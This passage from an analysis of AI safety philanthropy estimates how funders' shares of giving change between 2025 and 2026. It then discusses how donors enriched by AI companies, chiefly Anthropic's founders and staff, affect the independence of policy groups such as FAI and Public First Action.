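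| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 19 | 23 |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 |

On these numbers, Coefficient's share falls from 72 percent to 56 percent, while everyone else's giving would rise about fivefold, from $154 million to $793 million. The bulletin has only one annual figure for each of two smaller funders, which the table uses in both years. Leaving those funders out would change the shares by two percentage points at most.

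Most of that growth comes from two entries that could easily be wrong. The $350 million for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is based on the assumption that it will move as much money in the second half of 2026 as it seems to have moved in the first. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, and its $250 million is an estimate based on its plans for all causes. If both amounts were half as large, Coefficient's share would be 67 percent.

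The bulletin also counts some money twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes its own grants. Removing the duplicates would lower the total and slightly raise Coefficient's share.

Coefficient's share also includes money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. If those donors provided 15 percent of its AI money, roughly their share of all its giving in 2024, the couple's part would be 61 percent of the 2025 total and 47 percent of the 2026 total. The couple's real share could be lower, since Muehlhauser said that other donors mattered more in his area than elsewhere. It could also be higher, since the table counts Moskovitz's contributions to Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in other rows.

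Todd had estimated that a group Good Ventures would not fund could reach about a quarter of the money in 2024. A similar group might now reach closer to half of a much larger sum. The improvement is probably smaller for conservative policy work. The OpenAI Foundation is concentrating on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and their effects on young people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has done the most for FAI, is one of the few funders not expected to grow.

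### When the donors own AI companies

Much of the new money comes from people who got rich building AI, and more should follow. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The Bull Moose Project estimated the co-founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, based on a February valuation of $380 billion. At the June valuation, the same pledges would be worth about $96 billion if the founders' stakes had not shrunk.

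Nobody can force Anthropic's founders to honor their pledges, and many employees have made no formal pledge. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that the company's value could collapse, or that its staff could spend the money on luxuries such as yachts. Sam Anschell of Coefficient has still advised charities to prepare for more press attention and to invest early in "high-integrity conduct".

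A conservative group that accepts donations from Anthropic's staff avoids a tie to Moskovitz but gains one to a company that Trump's allies have spent months attacking. These donors also have a commercial interest in the group's conclusions, which Moskovitz mostly lacked when his fortune was in Facebook and the software company Asana. The Campaign Legal Center describes the political spending of Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as an attempt by a very small group to choose the people who will regulate it.

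Chip controls show how hard it can be to separate the motives. Public First Action rewards Republicans who support the controls. Many AI safety advocates want them because they could slow a dangerous race, and Anthropic, which also wants them, benefits because they hold back its Chinese competitors. Since the policy suits everyone involved, supporting it doesn't show whether the group is independent. A better test would be a bill that Anthropic opposed and safety researchers thought necessary. If Public First Action ran ads thanking the Republicans who voted for that bill, the charge that it works for Anthropic would be much harder to sustain.

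FAI has responded by taking money from a wide range of donors. Its corporate supporters have included Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, which disagree on many issues. It has also received grants from conservative foundations such as Bradley, Scaife and Searle. This makes it hard for any single AI company to punish FAI for an unwelcome report, but the companies together might still discourage it from proposing something the whole industry would oppose, such as a long halt to development.

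The new donors are also less varied than their names suggest. Public First Action's largest known donor, the co-founders' pledges, the employees' campaign gifts and perhaps much of Good Ventures' own endowment all depend on Anthropic's value. A crash in its shares would hit all of them in the same year, so a think tank with five donors could find that four were exposed to the same loss.
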